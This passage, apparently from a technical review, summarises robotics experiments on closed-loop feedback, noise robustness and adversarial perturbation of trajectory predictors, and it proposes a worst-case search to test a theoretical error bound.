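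Two robotics experiments compare behaviour with and without feedback. *Safe Streaming Flow Planning by Aligning Sampling Dynamics with Execution Dynamics* (2026) added noise to the velocity input of two predictors in simulated mazes. The predictor that used velocity to forecast position succeeded in closed loop in only 33% of runs in the smallest maze and none in the largest, even without added noise. The other predictor did not use velocity to forecast position, and its success rate stayed flat as the noise increased. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) measured how quickly a disturbance grows or shrinks while a robot's control network responds to it. In one setting, the disturbance shrank at only a few to a few tens of the tested moments per task.

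Random noise is unlikely to produce the worst error pattern, so a better test would search for that pattern. *AdvDO* (2022) searched for changes to observed tracks that would mislead a predictor, and tested their effect on two planners. Cars that replanned in closed loop collided and left the road less often than cars that followed a single plan. A similar search for the largest deviation would give a lower limit on $B(d)$. If a calculated bound were smaller than that limit, one of its assumptions would be wrong.
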